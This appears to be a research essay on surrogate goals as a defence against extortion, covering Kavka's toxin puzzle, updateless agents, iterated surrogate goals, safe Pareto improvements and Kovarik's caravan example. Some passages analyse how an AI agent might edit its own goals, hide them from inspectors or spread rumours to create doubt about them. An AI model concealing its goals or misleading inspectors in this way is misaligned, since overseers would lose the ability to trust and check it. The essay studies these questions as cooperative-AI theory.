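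But the billionaire's contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, make yourself forget the relevant facts, or set up outside incentives for drinking. Bob imposes no such terms. He needs to know whether Alice will pay, but he doesn't care how she became someone who pays. An agent that can edit its own goals can do what the hypnotist would have done. It doesn't have to make itself want something at will. It only has to want to make the edit, and it has the right kind of reason to do so because the edit serves its original goals.

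Building a successor is even easier in this respect. A programmer who doesn't care who wins can still write a chess program that pursues checkmate, and Alice can likewise build an agent that dreads spheres even if she doesn't dread them herself.

It is also doubtful that final preferences need reasons the way intentions do. Alice wants to live, and may have no further reason for it. If all final preferences are like that, a preference about spheres is no more deficient than her wish to survive. But if wanting something for its own sake involves seeing something good in it, an edit that only added V might leave her with an aversion she couldn't make sense of, which could affect how long the aversion lasted.

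The puzzle does apply to an agent that can neither edit itself nor build a successor. Most people are in roughly this position, and so is an AI system that has no access to its own workings. Such an agent won't acquire a surrogate goal just by seeing that having one would be an advantage.

### Keeping a resolution when paying gains nothing

Resolving to pay may not be a workable substitute for acquiring V. If Alice has acquired V, she has a reason to pay when the threat comes, because paying prevents something she now dreads. But if she has only resolved to pay, she is like the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle who already has the million and no longer has a reason to drink the toxin. Bob has already passed over the death threat, so she would lose 10 by paying him without protecting anything she values. If she foresees that she will reason this way, she may be unable to form the resolution,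 and a threatener who could read her intentions would find no intention to pay.

Kavka had made similar points about conditional intentions in an earlier article on deterrence. Deterrence succeeds when nobody tests a country's resolve to retaliate. A surrogate goal is harder to sustain by resolve alone, because every threat it deflects tests whether the agent will follow through.

Some philosophers believe the resolution can itself make the act rational. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, calls their central claim the Rational Action Principle: if it is rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, it is rational to perform it when those circumstances arise, whatever you would then prefer. David Gauthier defends this by comparing whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of pain, which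 is better than doing neither. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, but nobody can choose that course in advance, because you can intend to drink only if you believe you will.

The same comparison supports paying Bob. An agent that resolves to respond as if it cared, and then does so, loses less on average than one that makes no such resolution and faces default threats. An agent would lose nothing by making the resolution and then always refusing, but if it planned to do this, it would not have made the resolution.

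Levy rejects the principle, arguing that it can be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to carry out. Intending to drink helps you win the money, but drinking doesn't, so the reason for the intention is not a reason for the act. Someone might reply that you promised yourself to drink. Levy answers that such a promise creates no moral obligation when you made it only to get rich, and that the pain you would avoid by breaking it outweighs any practical obligation. The promise and the wish to avoid pain both serve your overall interest, but by the afternoon only avoiding the pain still advances it.

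Levy's objection seems right for an agent that decides again, when the threat arrives, which choice has the better consequences. Such an agent needs more than a resolution. It needs something that still works when it has to pay. Kavka's story includes a few suggestions, such as arranging that, if you fail to drink, all your assets go to your least favourite political party or a hired killer comes after you. The contract in the story rules these out, but Alice could sign a comparable agreement to forfeit more than 10 whenever she refused a surrogate threat that she ought to have paid. Paying would then be the cheaper choice, even though her goals hadn't changed. But she is supposed to refuse 20% of the time, so someone would have to judge which refusals broke the agreement.

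### Agents that choose whole policies

Baumann argues that an agent that follows updateless decision theory, by contrast, has no need to modify itself. Such an agent works out which policy would have been best to choose in advance, where a policy assigns a response to every situation the agent might face. It then follows that policy even when a single act looks bad for its goals. If the best policy for maximising U is to treat threats against the sphere as a maximiser of U + V would, the agent will do that while its goals remain U.

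In the worked example, an updateless agent that already concedes to 80% of default threats would respond to surrogate threats in the same way, because this policy halves its average loss. It would also consider refusing all threats of both kinds, which would work even better if threateners reliably avoided agents that never concede.

This works only if Bob's choice of threat depends on Alice's policy, so he must be able to predict or inspect it. If he can't, paying him has no influence on what he threatens, and the best policy is to refuse. Alice must also keep judging by the policy after she knows that the threat she faces is only about a sphere. In effect, she counts the 10 she pays as part of the price of not having received a death threat, even though no death threat can now follow. Someone who shares Levy's view will think she should stop counting it that way once the threat has arrived.

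An updateless agent would behave a little differently from an agent with V. Suppose a stranger who has never heard of the agent's policy threatens on a whim to make a platinum sphere. An agent with V dreads spheres and might pay. An updateless agent would refuse if it could be sure of the facts, because the stranger would have made the same threat whatever its policy was. It would also have a motive to take back some of any discount it offered Bob by conceding less often. If the surrogate threat costs Bob 18 to carry out instead of 20, the agent can concede 79% of the time and the threat is still worth 6.01 to him, just above the 6 he expects from a default threat. These refinements save the agent money, but they also give it more grounds for refusing, and Bob has to be confident when he makes his demand that none of them will apply.

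An agent that already decides in this way needs no new goal. Any other agent would first have to adopt the theory, and DiGiovanni treats resolving to follow it in future decisions as itself a commitment. Bob would then have to verify how Alice makes decisions rather than what she wants.

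## Whether the agent would keep the surrogate goal

After the change, Alice judges every further step by U′, in which a platinum sphere is as bad as her own death. She adopted the surrogate goal because it served her original goals. But Miller and colleagues judge any change by whether it serves the agent's current utility function, and Alice's now combines her original goals with the surrogate. An agent that is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense would foresee that this gives it new reasons to change itself again.

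Judged by its new goals, an agent that adopts a surrogate goal is no safer than before. In the worked example, an agent without a surrogate goal loses 18 per threat, 8 from concessions and 10 from executions. Suppose the surrogate goal deflects every threat but raises the loss from concessions by 5%, because threateners need some inducement to switch to the surrogate. By its original goals, the agent now loses only 8.4, all from concessions. By its new goals, it loses 18.4, since it minds an executed surrogate threat as much as an executed default threat.

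An agent in this position might hide the surrogate goal, delete it, try to make the threatened outcome impossible, or protect the surrogate goal with another one. The losses per threat would be:

| What the agent does | By its original goals | By its new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything as it is | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| Hides the surrogate goal, so that threateners return to default threats | 18 | 18 |
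| Deletes it, and threateners notice | 18 | 18, plus any harm from spheres it no longer prevents |
| Stops anyone from making spheres | 18, plus the cost | 18, plus the cost |
| Adds a second surrogate goal | 8.8 | 8.8 |

### Hiding it

Baumann correctly warns that Alice will want to keep quiet about the sphere, but secrecy saves her only 0.4 per threat as long as the number of threats stays the same.

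The agent is more tempted to hide her surrogate goal if publicizing it attracts threateners who would otherwise have left her alone. If the surrogate goal raises the chance of a threat from 50% to 55%, hiding it cuts her expected loss from 10.1 to 9 as measured by her new goals, but raises it from 4.6 to 9 as measured by her original goals. She would lose everything she had gained by adopting the surrogate goal, in return for a modest improvement by goals she didn't have when she adopted it.

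Alice can't easily make people forget a goal she has announced, but it may be enough to make them doubt it. In the earlier example, a threatener who was less than 75% sure of her sincerity went back to default threats whatever discount she offered. She could create that much doubt by turning away inspectors, or by spreading a rumour that she had got over her dread of spheres. Neither trick would succeed if she gave outsiders permanent access to her workings before the change.

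### Deleting it

Yudkowsky rejected the idea because he thought the agent would delete the surrogate goal. A utility function is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it, and can choose what its successor will value, would choose the same function again. Most utility functions pass this test, for the same reasons that agents tend to guard their goals. Yudkowsky considers V + W a rare exception. W makes the appearance of a certain string of characters on a slip of paper the worst of all events, but hardly anyone would write that string if the AI didn't mind it. The AI can work out that only its own aversion is likely to bring the event about, so it will want to leave W out of its successor's utility function.

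This is right about the slips of paper, but without W, an extorter would go back to threatening the things that humans care about, which the AI also values. Whether the AI would prefer that depends on which threats it minds more. In Yudkowsky's version, it has to mind threats about the slips more, because the slips are also meant to occupy an AI whose goals an error has reversed. A surrogate goal meant only for extorters can have the same weight as the original goal. Alice would then mind both kinds of threat equally, and deleting the surrogate goal would save her only the extra 0.4 in concessions.

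She has to weigh that saving against the spheres she would no longer prevent. Each counts as a loss of 100, so deleting the surrogate goal is a mistake by her new goals if it raises the chance of an accidental sphere by more than 0.4 percentage points for each threat she expects. She chose an object that almost never turns up by accident so that the surrogate goal wouldn't interfere with her life, but that also leaves her with little reason to keep the goal.

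Yudkowsky's suggested repair addresses this point by having W concern an event that would happen at least once anyway. The AI's aversion is then no longer the event's only cause, so the AI has a reason to keep guarding against it. Yudkowsky would also give W a low weight, but the repair can work without that if the event is easy to prevent. Suppose that, for each threat Alice expects, the event has a 1% chance of happening by itself and she can rule it out at a loss of 0.1. By her new goals, she gains 0.9 by staying on guard, which is more than the 0.4 she would save by deleting the surrogate goal.

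Ordinary aversions survive for the same reason. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's article pointed out that if designers have reason to protect an AI from blackmail by removing the worst outcomes from its utility function, the AI may have the same reason to remove them itself. Alice still has reason to keep her fear of death, even though it exposes her to blackmail, because most deaths have nothing to do with extortion, and without that fear she would soon die in an ordinary accident, such as being hit by a car.

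Threateners also have to find out about the deletion, a drawback Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. If Bob hasn't noticed that Alice no longer cares, he will still threaten to make the sphere. She will refuse, and half the time he will make it.

| | Loss per threat by her original goals | Loss per threat by her new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps the surrogate goal | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| She deletes it and Bob notices | 18 | 18 |
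| She deletes it and Bob doesn't notice | 0 | 50 |

Alice decides whether to delete the surrogate goal while she still dreads spheres, so by deleting it she would risk losing an extra 31.6 to save 0.4. She should delete it only if she is almost 99% sure that threateners will notice the deletion. Few people could be that sure, but an AI system whose goals others could inspect might be. Such a system is also the best candidate for having a surrogate goal, because others would believe it had one.

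The figures also show that Alice has no reason to delete the surrogate goal between hearing a surrogate threat and answering it, unless Bob would see her do it and withdraw the threat. This should reassure Bob, because he needs her to keep caring about the goal until she has answered.

### Guarding against the outcome

Oesterheld and colleagues worried that an agent with the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest capitalism. Similarly, someone who had come to fear water guns as much as real ones might campaign for a ban on water guns.

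How much an agent would spend to prevent harmless events depends mainly on how often they occur. If a sphere has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by accident, ruling that out is worth 0.0001 to Alice. But water guns are everywhere in summer, and an agent that dreaded them could spend most of its income trying to get rid of them. That spending would be worthwhile under its new goals but would do nothing for its original ones.

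A ban might also stop threateners from carrying out surrogate threats, but those who couldn't get platinum would go back to default threats. In the worked example, this makes the ban worth only 0.4 per threat. One surrogate threat in ten ends with Bob making the sphere, at an average loss of 10 per threat by the agent's new goals. An agent that overlooked the return to default threats might give up nearly that much to keep platinum out of private hands. If it gave up 9, it would lose 27 per threat by either standard.

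An agent that adopted a surrogate goal because it understood deflection would probably not make this mistake. A successor that dreaded spheres without knowing why might make it, so whoever builds the successor should also explain the purpose of the dread.

It is harder to judge how much Alice should defend against a particular threat. If she would hire a bodyguard after a death threat, then by her new goals she should spend as much to stop Bob from casting the sphere. By her original goals, that money is wasted, but if she spent nothing, Bob would find the surrogate threat easier to carry out than a death threat. A small difference could give him the incentive he needs to choose the surrogate threat, but a large one would encourage more threats.

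It may also be unclear what the equivalent defence would be. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the victim of a negative advertising campaign can respond with positive advertising, but this response has no obvious counterpart when the threat is to burn money.

The tests in situations where money might burn without a threat give some evidence about whether a model would guard money from burning in everyday life. In some of these situations, stepping in might have been sensible anyway, since a fire can do other damage. Others used the word "threat" in a different sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house with the owner's savings inside. The translation method changed behaviour least, because a message that the software doesn't classify as a surrogate threat reaches the model unaltered.

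To check whether the surrogate goal had changed the models' other values, the researchers also asked them whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, and found little or no change. These results are mildly encouraging, but the models were older ones making one decision at a time, with no opportunity to plan a series of actions or edit their own goals.

### Protecting it with another surrogate goal

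Judged by her new goals, Alice gains far more by repeating the original trick than by hiding or deleting the result. If she comes to dread a certain copper cube as much as the sphere, and threateners switch to the cube, her loss per threat falls from 18.4 to 8.8. Her reason is the same as the first time, except that the sphere is now among the things she wants to protect. Once she also worries about the cube, the same reasoning applies again.

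The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda calls these iterated surrogate goals and says the target may end up giving away much more than with a single surrogate goal, because the threatener needs an incentive to threaten each new goal instead of the previous one. If each added goal increases the agent's loss from concessions by 5%, then with n surrogate goals it loses 8 × 1.05ⁿ per threat. Measured by its original goals, this is the agent's whole loss, since threateners only carry out threats against the newest surrogate.

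| Number of surrogate goals | Loss per threat by the original goals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 13.0 |
| 16 | 17.5 |
| 17 | 18.3 |

The first surrogate goal reduces the agent's loss by 9.6 per threat, and each later one reverses part of that reduction. With the seventeenth, the agent is worse off than if it had adopted none. Yet each step made sense by the goals it held at the time. For example, with sixteen surrogate goals, the agent counts its loss as 27.5 per threat because it dreads the sixteenth outcome, and adopting a seventeenth reduces this to 18.3.

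The series would end after 32 additions, when the demand has grown from 10 to almost 50. The agent loses 50 on average by refusing, so it would not concede to a larger demand. By then it loses 38 per threat, measured by its original goals.

The 5% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1% per addition, the agent could adopt 81 surrogate goals before it was worse off than with none, while at 20% the fifth would make it worse off. If neither side had private information, the increase could be arbitrarily small. But the increase could also grow with each addition. Threateners know less about an agent's newest aversion than about its older ones, and in Baumann's models, deflecting threats more reliably takes a larger inducement when the threatener has private information. A threatener who has watched Alice go from spheres to cubes to cones may also suspect that she will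 have adopted another surrogate goal by the time he has cast a cone.

Foresight only partly solves the problem. An agent with one surrogate goal loses 18.4 per threat, as measured by its new goals. If it expects that adding a second would lead to eighteen or more, and a loss of at least 19.3, it will stop at one. If it expects to end up with ten, it will add the second, because its loss would fall to 13.0, but by its original goals it will have lost about half the benefit. An agent that foresaw this while it still had only its original goals would want to rule out further surrogate goals before adopting the first.

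### Ruling out further changes

Baumann agrees with Yudkowsky that the modified agent may want to remove or replace its surrogate goal, but doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. Alice could commit to never changing her utility function again, for instance by coming to value keeping her new goals for its own sake. An updateless agent would not need to do this, because it only acts as if it cared about the sphere and still judges everything by U.

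For this to work, Alice has to value keeping her goals more than what she could gain by changing them. Measured by her new goals, a second surrogate goal would save her 9.6 per threat. If she expects ten threats, she has to mind changing her goals almost as much as she minds dying. Bob could then also pressure her by threatening to tamper with her mind. That threat would be a bad one to attract, because someone who tampers with her mind may damage her original goals too.

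A dormant surrogate goal avoids some of these temptations. If only a threat can trigger the change in her goals, Alice judges by her original goals until then, and Baumann sees no incentive for her to remove the trigger. She also has no reason to campaign against spheres or to start dreading cubes. Once Bob has made his threat, she has little time to do any of these things before she has to answer. If she instead cares all along about spheres that people make as threats, she faces the same temptations as before, except that she has no reason to guard against accidents.

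Baumann doesn't know how an agent would implement a commitment against further change, and concedes, crediting Johannes Treutlein, that simply making change impossible could be a mistake. There may be good reasons to change one's utility function that nobody has thought of yet. Alice would have a foreseeable reason if mining advances made platinum cheap. Threats against her would multiply, and she should then switch from the sphere to a different object, which a total ban would prevent. If she had imposed the ban before she heard of surrogate goals, she could never have adopted one. DiGiovanni has this worry about developers who forbid their systems to change their values.

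A narrower rule would be better. Miller and colleagues suggested, for a different case, that an agent should refuse any later change that is worse according to its original goals. Measured by those goals, Alice's loss would rise from 8.4 to 18 if she openly deleted the surrogate goal, and to 8.8 if she added a second one, so the rule would stop her from doing either. But it would let her delete the surrogate goal in secret, which would reduce her loss to zero. If Bob knew that this was her only rule, he would have no reason to trust her.

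But secret deletion is very bad by her new goals, so she could allow only changes that are improvements by both her original and her new goals. This would rule out secret and open deletion as well as the second surrogate goal. She could still replace the sphere if platinum became cheap. The replacement would be an improvement by her original goals because it would reduce the number of threats, and by her new goals also because threateners would stop making spheres.

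Alice could put this rule into practice by keeping her original goals, giving the surrogate goal to a successor, and requiring both of them to consent to any change in the successor's goals. The successor would also have to decide for itself how hard to bargain. Alice would lose nothing by her original goals if Bob made a sphere, so she would be tempted to tell the successor never to give in. DiGiovanni compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, because agents that expect conflict to do less damage may make higher demands.

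## Whether another strategy would serve the agent better

In the worked example, a surrogate goal cuts Alice's average loss per threat from 18 to 9, judged by her original goals. That is better than doing nothing, but she could instead refuse every threat, punish anyone who makes one, or agree with threateners to settle failed bargaining without real harm.

### Refusing every threat, or punishing it

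Threateners gain nothing from an agent that never concedes. The threatener in the earlier example expects to gain 6 from a default threat against an ordinary target. It expects to lose 10 against a target that always refuses, because it carries out half of the refused threats and loses 20 each time. If every threatener knew that Alice would refuse, nobody would have reason to threaten her and she would lose nothing, which is a better result than any surrogate goal could give her.

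But she loses an average of 50 to each threatener she fails to deter. When the chance of a threat is 50%, her expected loss with the surrogate goal is 4.5, so always refusing is better only if it brings that chance below 9%. If a carried-out threat did 1,000 in harm instead of 100, refusing would have to bring the chance below 1.8%.

Alice would probably still receive some threats, because threateners may not believe that she will refuse, or may already have committed to carrying out their threats.

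Punishment works similarly. A threatener who expects to gain 6 from a threat will leave Alice alone if it expects to lose more than 6 to her retaliation, as the thief does with Robert Frank's angry briefcase owner. When retaliation fails to deter, carrying it out adds to her losses from the threat.

Both policies also leave threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish the agent by attacking its original goals. Baumann prefers a threatener-neutral change because of this risk. Suppose Bob expected to threaten Alice ten more times, for a total gain of 60, and she then announces that she will always refuse. He would lose 20 by attacking her original goals, so the attack is worthwhile for him if it has more than a one in three chance of making her drop the policy. If she had adopted a threatener-neutral surrogate goal instead, he would have lost nothing that an attack could win back.

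This argument is weaker if Alice can't drop her policy, since attacking her then wouldn't change it. Bob might still attack her to discourage others from following her example. A surrogate goal may not be exactly neutral for Bob either, but the larger concessions in Baumann's model of private information give him no reason to punish her.

Alice could also adopt a surrogate goal and refuse every threat. If the goal still deflected 90% of threats, she would lose 5 per threat, compared with 50 for refusing alone and 9 for the surrogate goal alone. On these figures, the combination is the best policy considered so far, even if it deters nobody. But threateners can work this out too, and a surrogate goal is no longer neutral if it makes Alice more likely to refuse.

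### Safe Pareto improvements and simulated conflict

Bob would have less to object to if the change left him at least as well off as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer define such changes formally. Some players hand a game Γ to representatives, such as lawyers or AI agents, and Π(Γ) is whatever outcome the representatives reach. The players could instead tell them to play a modified game Γˢ, which may rule out some actions and give the representatives different payoffs. The modified game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if

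u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where u lists what the outcome is worth to the players by their own goals, and the inequality holds for each of them.

The players can be certain of this without knowing how their representatives would have played the original game, provided two assumptions hold. Representatives never choose an action if another is better no matter what the other representatives do, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also requires that at least one outcome the representatives might reach becomes strictly better for someone, which excludes changes that do nothing.

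A surrogate goal nearly meets the definition if Alice is concession-equivalent, because Bob then does slightly better than before and a failed negotiation harms her less.

Simulated conflict is another safe Pareto improvement, and it doesn't require anyone to care about anything new. In the version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, the parties commit to bargain as they otherwise would, but to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if bargaining fails. The agenda mentions single combat as a historical precedent. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example similar to Powell's, a lottery for a disputed territory with the same odds as the war.

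If failure becomes less harmful, though, each side may demand more. Alice's dread of the sphere is supposed to prevent this. Without that dread, something else has to keep the parties as cautious as before.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this with what they call a token game. Each player writes a move on a piece of paper, they reveal the papers together, and binding commitments determine what they then really do. One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede outright, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this unprompted, but can commit to it in return for a payment. Player 1's payoff comes first in each pair:

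| | Chicken | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the last three rows of the token game, Player 2 really concedes and Player 1 hands over 3, 5 or 4 of the 8. If both papers say "dare", the players let chance decide. They crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so a player who would have dared in the real game has the same reason to write "dare". If the players had agreed never to crash, each would have had less to fear from daring. The remaining risk of a crash gives them a reason to concede, as the new dread does for Alice.

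Such agreements aren't possible in every game, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that in randomly generated games, payments substantially increased how often the players could find an improvement and how much they gained from it. If the players can also sell an outsider a stake in the result of the token game, an improvement exists in almost any game where the players' total payoff isn't fixed.

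For Alice, the main drawback of these schemes is that Bob has to agree to them. She can adopt a surrogate goal alone, before she knows who will threaten her, and Bob only has to choose the threat that suits him better. Extortion also offers less to simulate than a war does. A lottery can replace a war because it can also decide who gets the territory, but carrying out a threat decides nothing, so the obvious harmless substitute is for Bob to back down. If Alice knows that he will, his threat loses its force.

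But if both sides can make binding commitments, simulated conflict avoids several of the problems in the previous section. Alice has no new aversion that she might hide, delete or protect with another surrogate goal, and she uses no resources to prevent spheres.

### When both sides would agree

An agent may refuse to join an arrangement even if it would benefit everyone, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives two possible reasons. The agent might worry that others will bargain harder once they know it is willing to soften a conflict, whether or not they join the arrangement themselves. The parties might also insist on different improvements and fail to agree on any.

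DiGiovanni and colleagues looked for conditions under which these worries would not stop anyone from joining. They modelled an open-source game, in which the players' programs can read each other. A "renegotiation program" adds a procedure to an ordinary program, its default. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the renegotiation program follows its default. If the other does, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. When that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

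The paper illustrates this with two AI assistants choosing one of three slots for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield. Renegotiation lets them keep insisting, but fall back on the third slot if neither yields.

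Each player weakly prefers to use a renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. No punishment here means that whenever the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program responds to the renegotiation program as it would have responded to that program's default. Being willing to renegotiate then does no harm when renegotiation doesn't happen, and helps when it succeeds. DiGiovanni and colleagues defend the assumption by asking why anyone would treat a program differently for being willing to renegotiate if that willingness doesn't change how the program treats them.

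To deal with disagreements about which improvement to choose, they let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each player is willing to accept enough outcomes that both get at least as much as they would in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the meeting example, this guarantees each principal at least 1.

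The fallback is deliberately unattractive. According to the agenda, an agent gives its counterpart no perverse incentive to bargain harder if the fallback is no better for the counterpart than conceding everything would have been.

In extortion, the worst efficient outcome for Alice is to pay Bob the 10 he demands. If the guarantee applied, she would lose at most 10, instead of 100, whenever Bob would otherwise have carried out his threat. In the worked example he carries out one threat in ten, so her average loss would fall from 18 to at most 9. That is as good as a surrogate goal that deflects 90% of threats, and she would not have to dread anything new.

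However, the result depends on conditions that Alice can't bring about alone. Both programs must be able to read each other exactly, and the players must submit them at the same time, but an extorter often moves first. The agenda reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument holds without simultaneous commitments, but says this needs checking. It also questions the assumption about punishment, because agents may base their demands on crude information, such as whether a counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. Agents that don't use them may then bargain harder with those that do. The paper's second algorithm also offers its fallback unconditionally, which gives others a reason to exploit it, although according to the agenda, making the offer conditional should easily fix this.

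### The merchant who tells the guards to resist

Another objection, for which the agenda cites Kovarik, is that people may prepare differently for conflict if they know it will be harmless. In Kovarik's example, bandits ambush a merchant's caravan. The goods are worth 10, and each side spends 1 on food. If the caravan gives in to armed bandits, goods worth 2 are trampled and the two sides split the other 8, so each ends up with 3. If the caravan resists, the goods are destroyed, both sides suffer injuries, and each ends up with −2.

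A safe Pareto improvement seems easy to find. The bandits come unarmed, and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side ends up with 4. If it resists, it keeps its goods and ends up with 9, and the bandits lose only the 1 they spent on food. Either way, both sides are better off than if the bandits had come armed.

But before the caravan leaves, the merchant tells the guards whether to resist, and the bandit leader decides whether to use the harmless version. The merchant's payoff comes first:

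| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant orders the guards to give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Merchant orders the guards to resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits do better unarmed whatever the merchant orders. They get 4 instead of 3 if the guards don't resist, and −1 instead of −2 if the guards do. The merchant can foresee this and orders the guards to resist, which gives the merchant 9 instead of 4. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves the bandits with −1, whereas they would have had 3 if nobody had thought of unarmed ambushes.

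The bandits would therefore like to rule out the harmless version. If they can visibly commit to coming armed, and do so before the merchant gives the order, the merchant's best order is to give in, and the bandits get 3. Both sides then miss the chance to get 4 each. If the bandits can't make this commitment, they may take up farming, which is worth 1 to them.

The same logic that drives bandits out of business can also drive out people the merchant needs. Suppose the ambushers are rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and collect their fee in the same way. If they leave, the merchant gets −1 from sending any caravan, so the merchant sends none and gets 0, which is worse than the original 3.

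If many merchants trade along the route and most bandits come unarmed, merchants whose guards resist will earn more than the others. Such guards may then become common even if no merchant decides to exploit the bandits.

Alice would exploit Bob in the same way if she committed to refusing before adopting the surrogate goal. Bob would then do better to insist on default threats, just as the bandits do better to insist on weapons.

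Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew the players must credibly keep their other decisions as they would have been without the arrangement. He agreed that this requirement matters but thought players could often meet it. An agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions according to its new goals, so it has no chance to prepare as the merchant does. The problem is also smaller when the arrangement covers a single isolated encounter.

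In Oesterheld's other example, two clients send lawyers to negotiate for them and are bound by contract to pay the lawyers only according to the payoffs of the modified game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't mind the harmless outcome, but the lawyers lose money if it happens. A client can beg a lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has good reason to ignore this. Oesterheld conceded that clients might hire more aggressive lawyers because they expect conflict to be harmless, though many would use their usual lawyer, and it may be hard to tell how aggressive a lawyer is.

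The reply seems right about an agent that changes its own goals immediately. Suppose that, before giving any orders, the merchant really comes to dread fighting unarmed bandits as much as armed ones. Resisting unarmed bandits is then worth −2 to the merchant instead of 9, so the best order is to give in. The bandits then come unarmed, and both sides get 4. The problem in the meta-game arises because the merchant only wants the guards to act as if they cared about this.

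### Two tests of whether demands have changed

If the merchant promises only that the guards will treat unarmed bandits as they would treat armed ones, the merchant can keep that promise by ordering the guards to resist everybody. The bandits need a stronger promise, that the merchant will choose the order as if all bandits came armed. In this example, that means ordering the guards to give in.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda similarly distinguishes two conditions that an agent's counterpart might insist on. Under participation independence, the agent makes the same demands as if its counterpart had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart would not take part.

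An agent can meet the first condition without the second. The agenda's example is an agent that demands 60% of some resource whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse:

| Situation | Demand |
|---|---|
| The counterpart takes part | 60% |
| The counterpart turns out not to take part | 60% |
| The agent knew beforehand that the counterpart would not take part | 50% |

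The first two rows match, so the counterpart gains nothing by refusing to join. The difference between the second and third rows shows that the agent raised its demand because it expected the arrangement to protect it.

Participation independence ensures that an agent's counterpart is in no worse a bargaining position after joining than after refusing. In the simultaneous setting of DiGiovanni and colleagues, this condition and the assumptions about punishment are enough for each agent to prefer to take part. The renegotiation programs in their first result meet the condition automatically, because players choose their programs independently and each program makes the same demand whether or not the other renegotiates.

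The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled, and the agenda says only that some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that if an agent's counterparts refuse to take part, the agent is no more likely to end up in a conflict than if it had never counted on the arrangement. Without it, an agent that demands 60% because it expects a harmless fallback may end up in a real war if the fallback fails to happen.

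The caravan example suggests another reason to want the second condition. A merchant who orders the guards to resist all bandits, armed or not, meets the first condition, because the bandits do better by coming unarmed than by coming armed, as the simple argument implies. Yet the bandits are worse off than before anyone invented the unarmed ambush, because the merchant knows in advance that they may come unarmed. If they had been sure to come armed, the merchant would have told the guards to give in. A threatener with a say in whether surrogate goals become common would have reason to care whether those goals leave it worse off than before.

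Foreknowledge independence is also harder to verify. Bob can test whether Alice's demands or refusals depend on which threat he makes, but to check this he has to know how she would have bargained if she had never expected deflection. Once surrogate goals have been common for years, that question may have no clear answer, because a world without them would have differed in many other ways too.

### The right comparison, and the right order

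Even if Alice meets both conditions, the comparison that favours a surrogate goal may leave out better options. Oesterheld raised this problem in *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda recounts. A safe Pareto improvement is better than some default, such as telling a representative to play the original game as well as possible. But this does not show that an agent should use it, because some third strategy might be better than both.

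In Oesterheld and Conitzer's theory, the improvement is better than the original game for almost any way the representatives might play that game. The theory doesn't compare the improvement with every other instruction the players could have given their representatives, such as the merchant's order to resist. The harmless version of giving in improves on the default because it yields 4 instead of 3, but the merchant prefers the 9 from ordering the representative to resist.

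The table compares Alice's average loss per threat in the worked example under different ways of bargaining. It assumes that she receives the same number of threats, that the demand stays at 10 and that the surrogate goal deflects 90% of threats.

| How Alice bargains | Without the surrogate goal | With it, by her original goals | With it, by her new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes to 80% of threats | 18 | 9 | 18 |
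| Always concedes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always refuses | 50 | 5 | 50 |

So far, the case for the surrogate goal has rested on comparing the 18 with the 9 in the first row. That comparison can't justify ignoring the other rows, and an agent that bargains as it always has may be bargaining badly.

One way to close the gap is to find a change that improves on every way of bargaining, so that it no longer matters which one is the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this with renegotiation, which a player can add to any program. Similarly, in every row of the table, Alice does at least as well by her original goals with the surrogate goal as without it. Whichever way of bargaining turns out to be best, she can adopt the goal now and decide how to bargain later. The agenda relates this approach to what Oesterheld calls decision factorization, or splitting one large choice into separate decisions.

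The split works only if the first decision doesn't distort the second. Without a surrogate goal, Alice's best policy in the table is always to concede, and her worst is always to refuse. If she expects to have the surrogate goal but still judges policies by her original goals, always refusing becomes the best policy. Threateners who foresaw this would not keep making surrogate threats, so she would not actually limit her loss to 5.

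However, the three policies' losses, measured by her new goals, are the same as they were without the surrogate goal. The order of her commitments may therefore matter, because if she adopts the surrogate goal first and decides how to bargain afterwards, she has no more reason to refuse than she had before.

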